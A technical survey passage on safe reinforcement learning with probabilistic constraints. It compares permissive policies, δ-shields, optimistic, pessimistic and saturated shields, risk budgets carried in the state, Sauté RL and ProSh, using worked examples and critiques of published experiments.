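Later work extended the method to several agents. *Utilising Assured Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning within Safety-Critical Scenarios* (Riley, Calinescu and colleagues, 2021) built the abstractions as PRISM models. *Assured Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotic Systems* (Riley, Calinescu and colleagues, 2022) combined the approach with deep learning. Riley's thesis, *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Quantitatively Verified Constraints* (2022), tested it on robot teams that patrol an area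 while avoiding radiation, and on three agents that collect flags from nine rooms under surveillance. The thesis adds a way to adapt the constraints when the environment changes. These versions still depend on an accurate abstraction.

### Comparison with solving a CMDP

The main benefit of verifying first is that safety no longer depends on the learner. With a safe permissive policy, the reward can be unknown, noisy or badly specified, and the failure probability of each run still stays below λ. If the robot gets a new task in the same building, the designer can keep the permissive policy and train again. A Lagrangian learner would have to find a new multiplier and might exceed its budget while searching for it.

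A CMDP can still work when only the costs are unknown. Suppose, as in the janitor problem, that the transition probabilities are known and each action has a fixed cost that becomes visible once the robot tries it. A planner can set every unknown cost to its lower bound and solve the linear program with P≤λ(reach bad) as a constraint. The robot runs the resulting policy, and the planner replaces the lower bounds with the observed costs and solves the program again. Every policy the robot runs meets the threshold. Once a policy uses only actions with known costs, it must be optimal, because the planner has not overestimated the cost of any alternative.

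For the janitor grid, this linear program would have only 1,125 unknowns, one for each state-action pair, and could also find randomised policies. Junges and colleagues did not test this alternative. Its drawback is that the robot has to follow each policy exactly, whereas a permissive policy lets a standard learning algorithm choose freely. That freedom is more useful when the reward is noisy or keeps changing.

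Fixing the safe set first can also reduce performance. In the three-route example with both a budget and a threshold, the best policy was a coin toss between A and B. The safe set cannot include B, because a learner might then take it every time, so the robot can only take A and earns 1 instead of 1.5.

Conflicts between actions cause a further loss. In the example with four policies, suppose every run visits both states, a saves 10 units of fuel compared with b, and c saves 1 compared with d. A solver without information about fuel use may forbid a and keep c, and the best remaining policy then uses 9 more units of fuel than a with d. Junges and colleagues' loop would find the better policy in a later round, but a designer who stops after one list would not. Shields, which block a learner's unsafe actions while it runs, have a similar limit, because no shield can be both fully safe and fully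 permissive when some risk is allowed.

With λ = 0, none of this performance is lost. An action is then acceptable exactly when every state it can lead to has a minimal risk of 0. One list can allow all such actions without conflict, and it permits every safe policy, including the one with the lowest cost.

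## Shields that allow a stated probability of failure

A permissive policy fixes the set of allowed actions before learning starts. A shield checks each action the agent proposes during the run and replaces any that break the safety rule. Its checks can therefore also depend on what happened earlier in the run, unlike the lists of allowed actions used by Junges and colleagues.

### The classical shield

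*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses shields to enforce rules that the agent must never break, which corresponds to λ = 0. The designer supplies the rule as an automaton, together with a coarse model, without probabilities, of which observations can follow each action. A solver combines the two into a game in which the agent picks actions and an opponent picks any outcome the model permits. The winning region contains the states from which the agent can keep to the rule forever, whatever the opponent does. The shield allows an action only if every possible next state lies in this region.

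One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. Once the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds, and the tank must never overflow or run dry. If the agent opened the valve at 94 litres, 6 more litres could flow in before the agent could close it again, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. When the tank is nearly empty, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres. The game has only 602 states and leaves out the heater's energy use, which the agent has to learn.

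A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or let it choose freely and replace unsafe choices. With replacement, the designer has to decide whether to penalize the learner for the action it proposed or assign that action the reward that the replacement earned. In both cases the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

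The classical shield thus allows the same actions as the conflict-free list for λ = 0 in the previous section, so it is safe and permits every safe policy. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that the shield blocks an action only if the action would have a positive probability of breaking the rule in some environment that fits the coarse model. If the model is too coarse, the shield will block actions that are harmless in the real environment.

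The classical shield is of little use when some risk is unavoidable, because it blocks an action with a one-in-a-million chance of failure just as it blocks one that is certain to fail. If every action carries some risk, the winning region is empty.

### The δ-shield

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compared actions with each other instead. Let β(s, a) be the probability of failure if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts as safely as possible. For a chosen δ between 0 and 1, the shield allows a if

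δ · β(s, a) ≤ min_b β(s, b)

With δ = 1, only the safest actions pass, and with δ = 0 every action does. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. At least one action always passes. The shield stores the risks in a table, so the designer can change δ during a run without recomputing anything. Jansen and colleagues used this to loosen the shield whenever the agent stopped making progress.

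Jansen and colleagues tested the shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. A full model has to record which dots remain, and each dot doubles the number of states, which gives about 10⁵⁰ states for one maze. Whether a ghost catches the player depends only on where they are and how they move, so the researchers built a safety abstraction without the dots, which has about 10¹² states. They estimated the ghosts' behaviour by counting how often each ghost turned each way in small mazes, given the player's rough position.

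Even 10¹² states are too many for a model checker, so Jansen and colleagues considered only the next 10 steps and solved a separate problem of roughly a million states for each decision. They also kept the horizon short because, over an unlimited time, the probability of failure is often 1 whatever the agent does, and errors in the estimated behaviour accumulate.

Another shortcut was to compute the risk from each ghost separately and then combine the results, which can understate the danger. A player in a corridor between two ghosts could escape either one if the other were not there, so both separate risks may be close to 0 even though capture is certain.

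The table gives averages over 300 training games, with a Q-learning agent.

| Maze | Ghosts | Time to compute shield | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 584 s | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 1,072 s | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 3,681 s | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 19,941 s | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

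The shield raised the score in every maze, but with three or four ghosts the agent still lost nearly every game. Jansen and colleagues explain that ten steps are too few to keep the ghosts from surrounding the player. In a second test, a fork-lift truck had to deliver packages without hitting other trucks. It completed 16 per cent of its runs without a shield, 31 per cent with a shield at the two crossings nearest the exit, and 71 per cent with a shield at eight crossings.

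These are large improvements, but the comparison favours the shielded agent, which had a model of how the ghosts move. The unshielded agent had to learn to avoid them using three simple features, such as whether a ghost was one step away. The results therefore reflect the value of that model as much as the value of shielding.

### Why acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable run

An example adapted from *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows why the δ-shield cannot guarantee a threshold. In each run, the agent chooses twice between a cautious action, which never fails, and a risky one, which fails with probability 0.1. A last step then fails with probability 0.1, whatever the agent did before. The threshold is λ = 0.2.

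| Choices | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Cautious both times | 0.100 |
| Risky once | 0.190 |
| Risky both times | 0.271 |

The agent may therefore take the risky action once, at either point. But the δ-shield calculates each action's risk on the assumption that the agent will be cautious afterwards, so at both points it compares a risk of 0.19 with a minimum of 0.1. If δ is at most 0.526, the shield allows the risky action both times, and the run can fail with probability 0.271. If δ is higher, it blocks the risky action both times, so no value of δ allows the action exactly once. With ten such points instead of two, an agent that always took the risky action would fail with probability 0.69, although the shield would calculate each risky action as only 1.9 times as risky as the alternative.

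Jansen and colleagues acknowledged that a sequence of bad choices could still make failure likely. They considered calculating each action's risk on the assumption that the agent makes the worst possible choices afterwards, and allowing only actions whose risk is below a fixed limit, but such a shield may leave the agent with no allowed action in some states. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which builds shields for learned models, points out that a memoryless shield that applies a fixed limit to the lowest achievable risk at each step may let the agent reach states where the guarantee no longer holds.

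The δ-shield can also be far too strict. Where the minimal risk is 0, the condition becomes δ · β(s, a) ≤ 0, so any δ above 0 blocks every risky action. With δ = 0.5, the shield blocks a one-in-a-million risk in such a state but allows a risk of 0.6 in a state where the minimum is 0.3. An additive version, which allows an action if it raises the risk by no more than a fixed amount, avoids this inconsistency, but the small increases it allows can still add up over a run.

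### Why no shield can be perfect

Heck and colleagues asked whether a better rule could solve the problem. They allowed the shield to use the whole history of the run, including the probabilities with which the agent chose its earlier actions. A perfect shield would have two properties:

- Strong safety: whatever policy the agent follows, the shielded run fails with probability at most λ.
- Strong permissiveness: the shield never changes a policy that already meets the threshold on its own.

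The classical shield has both properties when λ = 0. Heck and colleagues proved that for every λ strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state model for which no shield has both.

In this example, λ = 0.5, and the run moves from the initial state s₀ to s₁ or s₂ with equal probability. In each, the agent chooses between a safe action, which leads to a good final state, and an unsafe one, which always leads to the bad state.

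| Action in s₁ | Action in s₂ | Probability of failure | Meets the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0 | Yes |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0.5 | Yes |
| Safe | Unsafe | 0.5 | Yes |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 1 | No |

A strongly permissive shield must not change the policy in the second row, so it has to allow the unsafe action after the path s₀, s₁. It must not change the policy in the third row either, so it also has to allow the unsafe action after the path s₀, s₂. The shield therefore never changes the policy in the last row. That policy fails with certainty, so the shield is not strongly safe.

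The proof works because a run visits only one of the two states. Whether the shield should allow the unsafe action in s₁ depends on what the agent would have done in s₂, and the run gives no information about that. Memory therefore does not help here, whereas in the previous section it could resolve a conflict between two actions because both occurred in the same run.

The same construction works for other thresholds with different probabilities. For λ = 0.01, suppose the run reaches s₁ and s₂ with probability 0.01 each and otherwise ends safely. The agent may then take the unsafe action in one of the two states but not in both. Some models can still have a perfect shield despite the theorem. In the example with two risky points, a shield that blocks the second risky action once the agent has taken the first is perfect for deterministic policies.

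### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

No shield can have both properties in general, so Heck and colleagues defined one shield for each. Both shields keep a running total along the path, but they account differently for the branches that the run did not take.

The optimistic shield adds up the extra risk the agent has taken. Each choice contributes

(probability of the path so far) × (risk of the choice − minimal risk of the state)

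The shield allows the choice as long as the total stays at or below λ − β(s₀), the spare risk at the start. Otherwise, it restricts the agent to the safest actions. This calculation assumes that the agent behaves perfectly safely on every other branch.

The optimistic shield is strongly permissive, because the extra risk along one path can never exceed the extra risk of the whole policy. Its safety guarantee is weak, ensuring only that for each path, some safe policy would have made the same choices. In the five-state model, each unsafe action adds 0.5 · (1 − 0) = 0.5, which is exactly the extra risk allowed. The shield therefore allows both actions, and the probability of failure can reach 1.

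Randomised policies can cause the same problem in the example with two risky points. Suppose the agent tosses a coin at the first point and always takes the risky action at the second. The amount to spare is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The coin toss adds 0.045, and the risky action adds another 0.0405 or 0.045, depending on how the coin landed. The total is below 0.1 on both paths, so the shield never interferes. But the policy's extra risk includes both branches, 0.045 + 0.0405 + 0.045 = 0.1305, so it fails with probability 0.2305, which is above the allowed 0.2.

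The pessimistic shield starts from the highest failure probability that any policy can reach and adds up the reductions made by the agent's choices. Until that probability falls to λ, the shield permits only the safest actions. It is strongly safe, but its permissiveness is weak, meaning it may change a choice whenever some unsafe policy would have acted the same way so far.

In the example with two points, the worst-case probability of failure is 0.271. A cautious first action lowers it to 0.19, and the agent is then allowed to take the risky action at the second point. The pessimistic shield blocks a risky first action even if the agent would have been cautious at the second point and met the threshold. In the five-state model, it blocks both unsafe actions, so the agent can use none of the permitted failure probability.

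### Saturated shields

Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if it cannot allow any more policies without becoming unsafe. The five-state model has infinitely many saturated shields. For any p between 0 and 1, a shield can allow the unsafe action with probability up to p in s₁ and up to 1 − p in s₂. The failure probability is then at most 0.5·p + 0.5·(1 − p) = 0.5. With p = 1, the agent can always take the unsafe action in s₁ but can never take it in s₂. With p = 0.5, the agent can take the unsafe action up to half the time in each state. None of these shields is more permissive than the others, since each allows some policies that the rest forbid.

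A saturated shield exists for every MDP and every achievable threshold, but the proof gives no general method for finding one. Heck and colleagues therefore build shields that approach saturation, using records of what an agent has tried to do.

The offline construction starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then goes through a log. Each entry is a history and the choice the agent made after it. For each entry, the tool does the following:

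1. It allows this choice and the earlier choices that led to it.
2. It computes the highest failure probability of any policy that the enlarged shield would leave unchanged. To do so, it works backwards from the ends of the logged histories and uses the minimal risk for everything beyond them.
3. If the result is at most λ, it keeps the new entry. Otherwise, it removes the entry again.

If the log for the five-state model starts with the unsafe action in s₁, the shield accepts it and then has to reject the unsafe action in s₂. If the order were reversed, it would accept the action in s₂ instead. Early entries can therefore use up allowed risk that would have been more useful for later ones. The finished shield is safe, and it matches some saturated shield on every entry in the log.

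The online construction needs no log. In the first episode, the agent may take only the safest actions, while the tool records the actions the agent proposes. Between episodes, the tool adds these proposals by the same procedure. The shield therefore blocks every risky choice the first time the agent proposes it, even if the choice is harmless overall.

Heck and colleagues show that it is unsafe to update the shield at every step and allow such choices immediately. In the five-state model, the update would allow the unsafe action in s₁ when a run reaches s₁, and the one in s₂ when a run reaches s₂. Each update by itself produces a safe shield, but the agent could take the unsafe action in whichever state it reached, and would then always fail.

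A memoryless shield makes the same decision in a given state regardless of the history. It needs less data, because one entry covers every path to that state, but it cannot allow a risky action after one path and forbid it after another. For deterministic policies, it is essentially the same as the permissive policies of the previous section.

| Shield | Does it guarantee the threshold for every policy? | Which safe policies does it leave unchanged? |
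|---|---|---|
| Safest actions only (classical) | Yes | All if λ = 0, otherwise only the safest |
| δ-shield | No | No guarantee |
| Optimistic | No | All |
| Pessimistic | Yes | Those that rule out an unsafe continuation early enough |
| Saturated | Yes | A set that no safe shield can enlarge |
| Offline or online | Yes | More as data accumulates, approaching a saturated shield |
| Memoryless, built from a log | Yes | Limited by the lack of memory |

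### How the shields performed

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on four models. One is a corridor with slippery cells and a pit, and another is a power-management problem in which a device should serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out. The other two are drone deliveries with obstacles and a zone where other drones may be flying. Each model had three thresholds and three agents. One agent was greedy and ignored safety, one was timid and trained to prefer safe choices, and one acted at random. In every model, some policy could avoid failure completely.

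The table shows selected results for the greedy agent. Each cell gives the probability of failure and the share of the agent's choices that the shield left unchanged.

| Model | States | λ | No shield | Safest actions only | Additive δ-shield | Online | Offline | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 15 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0; 2% | 0; 2% | 0.100; 20% | 0.100; 20% | 0; 2% |
| Power management | 797 | 0.01 | 0.479 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.010; 79% | 0.010; 79% | 0.009; 79% |
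| Power management | 797 | 0.2 | 0.479 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.062; 87% | 0.097; 91% | 0.155; 92% |
| Small drone | 1,859 | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0; 21% | 0.240; 100% | 0.160; 54% | 0.200; 66% | 0.054; 24% |
| Large drone | about 87,000 | 0.2 | 0.912 | 0; 16% | 0.139; 92% | 0.197; 73% | 0.200; 74% | 0; 16% |

In the power-management model with λ = 0.01, the additive δ-shield blocked practically nothing and left the failure probability at 0.479, while the online shield held it at about 0.01. These two figures are not quite comparable because Heck and colleagues computed the first by model checking but estimated the second from simulated runs of 50 steps, which probably ended before some failures could happen. In the same kind of simulation, the optimistic shield also blocked practically nothing, yet the estimated failure probability was only about 0.165. The offline shield is a fairer comparison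 for the additive δ-shield because its failure probability of 0.010 also comes from model checking.

The gain in permissiveness was small at strict thresholds. At λ = 0.01, the online shield allowed 79 per cent of the greedy agent's choices in the power-management model, compared with 77 per cent for a shield that permits only the safest actions. At λ = 0.2, the differences were much larger. The original δ-shield allowed no risky action in any test, because the minimal risk was 0, and the pessimistic shield was about as strict. The optimistic shield often allowed every action. With the random agent in the corridor, it left the failure probability at about 0.73.

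The δ-shield sometimes did well. On the large drone model with λ = 0.2, its additive version allowed more of the greedy agent's choices than the online and offline shields did, and had a lower probability of failure. It happened to suit that agent and model, but its definition does not guarantee such a result.

Memory helped in the corridor and drone models when the agent was greedy, but it could also make a shield block choices unnecessarily. In the power-management model, the random agent fails with probability 0.131 without any shield, so at λ = 0.2 a shield does not need to block anything. The memoryless shield allowed all of the agent's choices, while the offline shield blocked 16 per cent. A random agent seldom repeats a long history, so a shield that evaluates each history separately probably learns little from its log.

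The new shields were fast enough for many uses. Including simulation time, the online shield handled between 700 and 1,800 decisions per second on one processor core, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the classical shield. With 200 steps per episode instead of 50, the online shield slowed to about 300 decisions per second on the small drone model.

The offline and online shields used between 40 and 432 megabytes of additional memory, while the classical shield never used more than about 11. The online shield needed 432 megabytes for the small drone model but only 99 for the large one, because its memory use depends mainly on how many different choices it has recorded. The offline shields used a log of a million steps, but 40,000 steps were usually enough to bring them close to their final permissiveness.

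These experiments measured safety and permissiveness, but not reward. A shield that blocks one important choice may reduce an agent's reward more than a shield that blocks many unimportant ones.

### Judging a path and choosing a policy

A CMDP solver avoids the impossibility theorem because it chooses the whole policy itself. Suppose that in the five-state model the unsafe action earns 10 in s₁ and 4 in s₂, while the safe actions earn nothing. With a failure probability of at most 0.5, the linear program assigns all the permitted risk to s₁, and the resulting policy earns 5 on average. A saturated shield with p = 1 would allow this policy. But an offline shield whose log begins with the unsafe action in s₂ would allow the agent to earn only 2, and the pessimistic shield would allow it to earn nothing.

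A designer could solve the CMDP first and base the shield on the best division of the risk, but this requires knowing the reward in advance, which would leave the agent little to learn.

The shield has the advantage of working with any agent, including a learner whose policy changes after every episode or a controller whose supplier does not reveal how it works. The CMDP solver's guarantee covers only the policy it computed. A designer who has to protect an agent whose policy is unknown must accept that a strict threshold will leave some of the allowed risk unused.

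The theorem applies to shields that use only the path so far and the agent's choices along it. If the agent also had to specify how it would divide the permitted risk among the possible next states, a shield could enforce that division. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues make this possible by adding a risk budget to the state.

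## Carrying a risk budget in the state

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues pair each state s with a risk budget q, the probability of failure that the agent may still incur from that point on. A run starts with q = λ. At each step, the agent picks an action, or a random mixture of actions, and also assigns a budget to every state that could come next. The shield accepts the choice if it meets two conditions:

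1. The average budget of the next states, weighted by their probabilities, is at most q.
2. Every next state gets at least the upper bound on its minimal risk, which a model checker computes in advance.

A bad state has a minimal risk of 1, so its budget must be 1. An action that leads straight to a bad state with probability 0.1 therefore needs a budget of at least 0.1. The second condition ensures that the safest action fits the budget in every state the run can reach, so the agent always has an allowed action.

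The Lyapunov method of Chow and colleagues also gives each state an allowance, but that allowance is the same whatever path the agent took to reach the state. A risk budget depends on the risks the agent has already taken and on where it has chosen to allocate the rest of the budget.

### One step with numbers

In the earlier example with two risky points, each risky action fails with probability 0.1, the last step fails with probability 0.1 in any case, and the threshold is λ = 0.2.

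Suppose the agent takes the risky action at the first point. With probability 0.1 the run enters the bad state, which has a budget of 1, and with probability 0.9 it continues with some budget q′. The first condition requires 0.1·1 + 0.9·q′ ≤ 0.2, so q′ can be at most 0.111. At the second point, the risky action needs a budget of at least 0.1·1 + 0.9·0.1 = 0.19, which is more than the agent has left, while the cautious action needs only 0.1. The agent can therefore take the risky action with probability p and the cautious action otherwise, provided that 0.19p + 0.1(1 − p) ≤ 0.111, so p can be at most about 0.12.

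| Chance of the risky action at the first point | Budget left at the second point | Highest chance of the risky action there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.158 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.12 |

In every row, the run fails with probability at most 0.2. The optimistic shield violated the threshold because it let the agent in the middle row take the second risk every time.

The budget also resolves the conflict in the five-state model, where the run moves to s₁ or s₂ with equal probability and λ = 0.5. The agent must now commit to a budget for each state before it learns which one it will reach. If it assigns 1 to s₁ and 0 to s₂, it may take the unsafe action only in s₁. With the rewards used earlier, 10 for the unsafe action in s₁ and 4 in s₂, it earns 5 on average. If it assigns 0.5 to each state, it may take the unsafe action half the time in each and earns 3.5 on average.

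The drawback is that the shield no longer works with every agent. A designer cannot wrap it around an existing controller that outputs only actions, because the shield also needs budgets.

### What the theorems guarantee

By the safety theorem, every memoryless policy in the enlarged model, meaning every policy that chooses actions using only the pair (s, q), fails with probability at most λ. The average budget never rises from one step to the next, and every failed run holds a budget of 1, so the share of failed runs cannot exceed the starting budget. This argument doesn't depend on rewards or the quality of the learner, so the same bound holds for trained and untrained neural networks.

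A policy that takes q as an input needs no other memory. The machine that earned more by working fast once uses its entire budget of 0.1 on that step. This leaves q = 0, so it can only work slowly from then on, even though it keeps no record of its past actions.

The optimality theorem has three parts:

- For any valid upper bound on the minimal risk, some memoryless and deterministic policy is optimal in the enlarged model.
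- If the bound is exact, this policy earns as much as the best policy of any kind that meets the threshold in the original model.
- If the bound is only approximate, the best reward under the shield approaches that optimum as the bound becomes more accurate, provided that Slater's condition holds.

When the bound is exact, the shield excludes no safe policy. Setting the budgets to a safe policy's true failure probabilities always meets both conditions, so the shield leaves that policy unchanged. A policy that is deterministic in the enlarged model can still randomize in the original model, because a single choice in the enlarged model may be a mixture of two ordinary actions.

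Slater's condition requires some policy to fail with a probability strictly below λ. If the minimal risk at the start is instead exactly λ, any upper bound with even a tiny numerical error exceeds λ, and the run has no valid starting budget even though a safe policy exists. The third part of the theorem also gives no rate, so a user cannot tell from it how much a given numerical error may reduce the reward.

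*RECREG* (2026) takes a simpler approach, fixing a risk allowance for each step in advance and falling back on a safe policy when necessary. If the safe policy alone meets the threshold and the allowances add up to no more than λ, the whole run meets it too. A run with no fixed end needs allowances that shrink quickly enough to have a finite sum, for instance λ/2, λ/4, λ/8. The tenth step then gets less than a thousandth of λ, even if taking a risk there would bring the most reward. The budget of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues lets the agent save the risk for that step.

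### Learning inside the shield

Any standard algorithm can learn in the enlarged model, but a neural network's outputs must be converted into a permitted mixture of actions, because the network has a fixed number of outputs while the set of permitted mixtures changes with the state and the budget. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues have the network output a first and a second choice of action, together with the budgets. If the first choice fits the budget, the agent takes it. If only the second fits, the agent mixes the two, giving the first as much weight as the budget permits. If neither fits, the shield uses a weighted average of permitted mixtures.

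They trained PPO in this way on six environments, after computing the upper bounds by interval iteration. The last column below shows how many failures the threshold permits on average over all of training if every episode runs to its full length. When episodes end sooner, training includes more of them, so the threshold permits more failures.

| Environment | States | Threshold λ | Longest episode | Training steps | Failures permitted |
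|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour bomb, small | 81 | 0.05 | 100 | 25,000 | 12.5 |
| Colour bomb, large | 900 | 0.05 | 250 | 100,000 | 20 |
| Bridge crossing, two versions | 400 each | 0.01 | 600 | 200,000 each | 3.3 each |
| Media streaming | 462 | 0.001 | 40 | 25,000 | 0.6 |
| Pac-Man | over 100,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 500,000 | 5 |

In the colour-bomb and bridge worlds, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal worth 1 point without stepping on a bomb or into lava. Its moves go in the wrong direction with probability 0.1 in the colour-bomb worlds and 0.04 in the bridge worlds. In media streaming, the agent keeps a data buffer from running empty and may use the fast download rate at most 20 times in 40 steps. This is a run-cost threshold, and the state includes a counter for the fast steps. The Pac-Man maze has one ghost, and the figure of 100,000 states is for the safety abstraction, which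 leaves out the coins.

Shielded PPO stayed within the threshold throughout training in every environment. It reached a reward of 1, or nearly 1, in all four grid worlds. It usually learned slightly more slowly than unshielded PPO, and much more slowly in the bridge worlds, where unshielded PPO headed straight for the goal. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, which had to learn the constraint from the costs they incurred, seemed to learn it correctly but earned much less reward than shielded PPO in every environment.

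### Was the comparison fair?

The shield receives the exact transition probabilities of everything that affects safety, while PPO-Lagrangian and CPO start without them. The experiments therefore show the benefit of having such a model, but not that a risk budget is a better way to learn without one.

The strict thresholds make this advantage especially large. The two baselines updated their policies after every 2,048 steps, which in the bridge worlds may be only three or four episodes. With four episodes, the estimated failure rate is 0 if none fail and 25 per cent if one does, so a batch gives almost no evidence of whether the true rate is above 1 per cent. In media streaming, 25,000 steps make 625 episodes. A policy with a failure rate of 0.001 would more likely than not complete all of them without failing, so no learner could confirm that it met a threshold of 0.001 from that much experience.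 The Lagrangian learner also began with a multiplier of 10, which may have made it too cautious.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested whether the strict threshold caused the baselines' poor results by raising it to 0.5 and running each method three times. CPO then found the best policy in the small colour-bomb world and in media streaming while staying roughly within the limit, but it needed far more steps than the shielded agent. PPO-Lagrangian did not converge in either environment. In the larger colour-bomb world and both bridge worlds, neither baseline converged within a million steps. Strict thresholds therefore explain only part of the baselines' poor results, though three runs per method is a small sample.

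A solver with access to the same model would have been a more informative baseline. In the grid worlds the reward cannot exceed 1, so the shielded agent was clearly close to the optimum. In media streaming it ended with a negative reward, and the published results don't show how far that was from the optimum. A linear program with a variable for each state, action and time step would have about 37,000 variables there and would give the exact answer. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues reject linear programming because it scales poorly, which is a good reason for Pac-Man but not for a problem of this size.

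They call it a strong assumption that the safety probabilities are known, and suggest learning cautious estimates of them during training. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* computes shields from such estimates. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) carries a budget in the state when the probabilities are uncertain.

### How many failures "safe throughout training" permits

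With a threshold of λ = 0.01 per episode, a learner that needs 10,000 episodes may fail in 100 of them on average without breaking its guarantee. If it uses its full budget in every episode, its chance of completing training without a failure is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10⁴⁴.

That may be acceptable if a failure means a dropped parcel, but if it could put a person in hospital, the designer has to start from how many failures are tolerable over all of training. Setting λ = 0.05/10,000 = 0.000005 for each episode keeps the chance of any failure in 10,000 episodes to at most 5 per cent. In principle, the designer could also treat the whole of training as one long run with a single budget of 0.05, so that the agent could carry unused risk over to later episodes.

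Neither approach can remove unavoidable risk. When the minimal risk of an episode is 0.001, 10,000 episodes produce at least 10 failures on average, whatever shield the designer uses. The remaining options are to train in a simulator, learn from fewer episodes or change the environment. A guarantee that holds "throughout training" is still much stronger than one that starts at convergence, because an unshielded learner may fail in most of its early episodes.

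### Budgets that no run may exceed

A different kind of budget records what the run has already spent. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining cost budget z to the state. It starts at the full budget and changes at each step by the rule

z′ = (z − c(s, a)) / γ

where γ is the discount factor for costs. The division is there because a discounted budget stretches further the later the agent spends it. With γ = 1, the rule simply subtracts the cost. Once z falls below zero, the agent receives an infinite penalty, so an optimal policy never overspends if it can avoid it.

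Learning algorithms cannot work with infinite penalties, so Sootla and colleagues replace them with a large number n. They prove that the optimal values approach those of the original problem as n grows, but the solution for any particular n is only approximate. For example, if exceeding the budget brings a total penalty of 100 and a risky move gains 1 unit of reward, the agent will still choose the risky move whenever the chance of exceeding the budget is below 1 per cent. The penalty alone therefore cannot guarantee that the agent stays within budget.

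The method is practical because it changes only the environment. A small wrapper tracks z, and PPO or any other algorithm can train on the wrapped environment without modification. The policy also takes the remaining budget as input, so Sootla and colleagues can train it with randomly chosen starting budgets and obtain one policy for a range of limits.

*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* uses exact planning for the same kind of limit. McMahan and Zhu require the budget to hold at every moment, which matters when costs can be negative. For example, if driving uses fuel and a filling station replaces it, the total at the end of the trip may be within budget even though the tank ran dry halfway.

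The planner builds its states forwards from the start. From each pair of a state and a total cost so far, it keeps only the actions that are certain to stay within the budget at the next step, and adds the pairs these can lead to. The resulting model has no separate constraint, so an ordinary planner or learner can then solve it. Dead ends, where every available action could exceed the budget, may still occur unless the agent always has a zero-cost action.

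McMahan and Zhu prove that randomising does not help under such a limit, because for every randomised policy there is a deterministic one that earns at least as much and never costs more. They also prove that the best reward can jump when the budget changes slightly. In the three-route example, with a budget of 4 for every run, the robot takes route C, which always costs 4, and earns 3. With a budget of 3.99, it can use neither C nor B, which sometimes costs 10, so it takes A and earns 1. Under an expected-cost budget, the same reduction lowers its reward by only a third of 0.01. When every run must stay within two budgets, even finding a policy that does so is NP-hard.

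Per-run budgets suit a fuel tank or a fixed sum of money, but they cannot express a limit that some runs may exceed. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives an example in which the expected cost may be at most 0.5. The best policy tosses a coin between two first actions, which gives an expected cost of exactly 0.5 and an expected reward of 0.5. One action leads to a run that costs more than 0.5, so a classical shield and a per-run budget both block it. With a risk budget, the agent can assign each action its own expected cost. The two costs average 0.5, so the risk budget permits the coin toss.

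### ProSh: risk budgets for expected costs

ProSh transfers the idea of a risk budget to CMDPs and does without a model. The budget x in each state is now the expected discounted cost that the agent may still incur. In place of minimal risks from a model checker, the shield uses a neural network, the backup critic, which estimates the lowest expected cost that can follow each action. The agent proposes a probability and a budget for each action, and the shield then does the following:

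1. It raises the budget of any action that is below the critic's estimate for that action.
2. It computes the average budget of the proposal, discounted by one step.
3. If this average is at most x, it leaves the proposal unchanged.
4. If the average is too high, it mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost, with just enough probability to bring the average down to x.
5. If even that action costs more than x, the agent takes it anyway.

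For example, suppose x = 2 and there is no discount. The agent proposes to go fast or slowly with equal probability and gives these actions budgets of 5 and 2, which average 3.5. The safest action is to stop, at an estimated cost of 1. The shield makes the agent stop with probability 0.6 and follow its proposal otherwise, because 0.6·1 + 0.4·3.5 = 2.

The guarantee depends on the critic. If its estimates are wrong by at most Δ in any state and for any action, the expected cost of a shielded policy is at most

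x₀ + 2Δ / (1 − γ)

where x₀ is the starting budget. The proof in the paper's appendix has x₀/γ in place of x₀, a difference of half a per cent for the γ = 0.995 used in the experiments. The second term is the more serious one. With this γ, it equals 400Δ, so an error of 0.025 is enough to double a budget of 10. The bound also uses the largest error anywhere, which nobody can measure in a continuous environment, and the error is likely to be large early in training, when protection matters most. The designer can start with a smaller budget to leave a margin, but has to guess how large the margin should be.

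Exploration adds to the cost. ProSh proves a further bound for an agent that replaces its chosen action with an arbitrary one in a small share of steps. With costs of at most 1 per step and γ = 0.995, the term that exploration adds to the bound stays below 1 only if the agent does this in no more than about 1 step in 40,000. The implementation instead adds random noise to every action, and it is not obvious that the theorem covers this.

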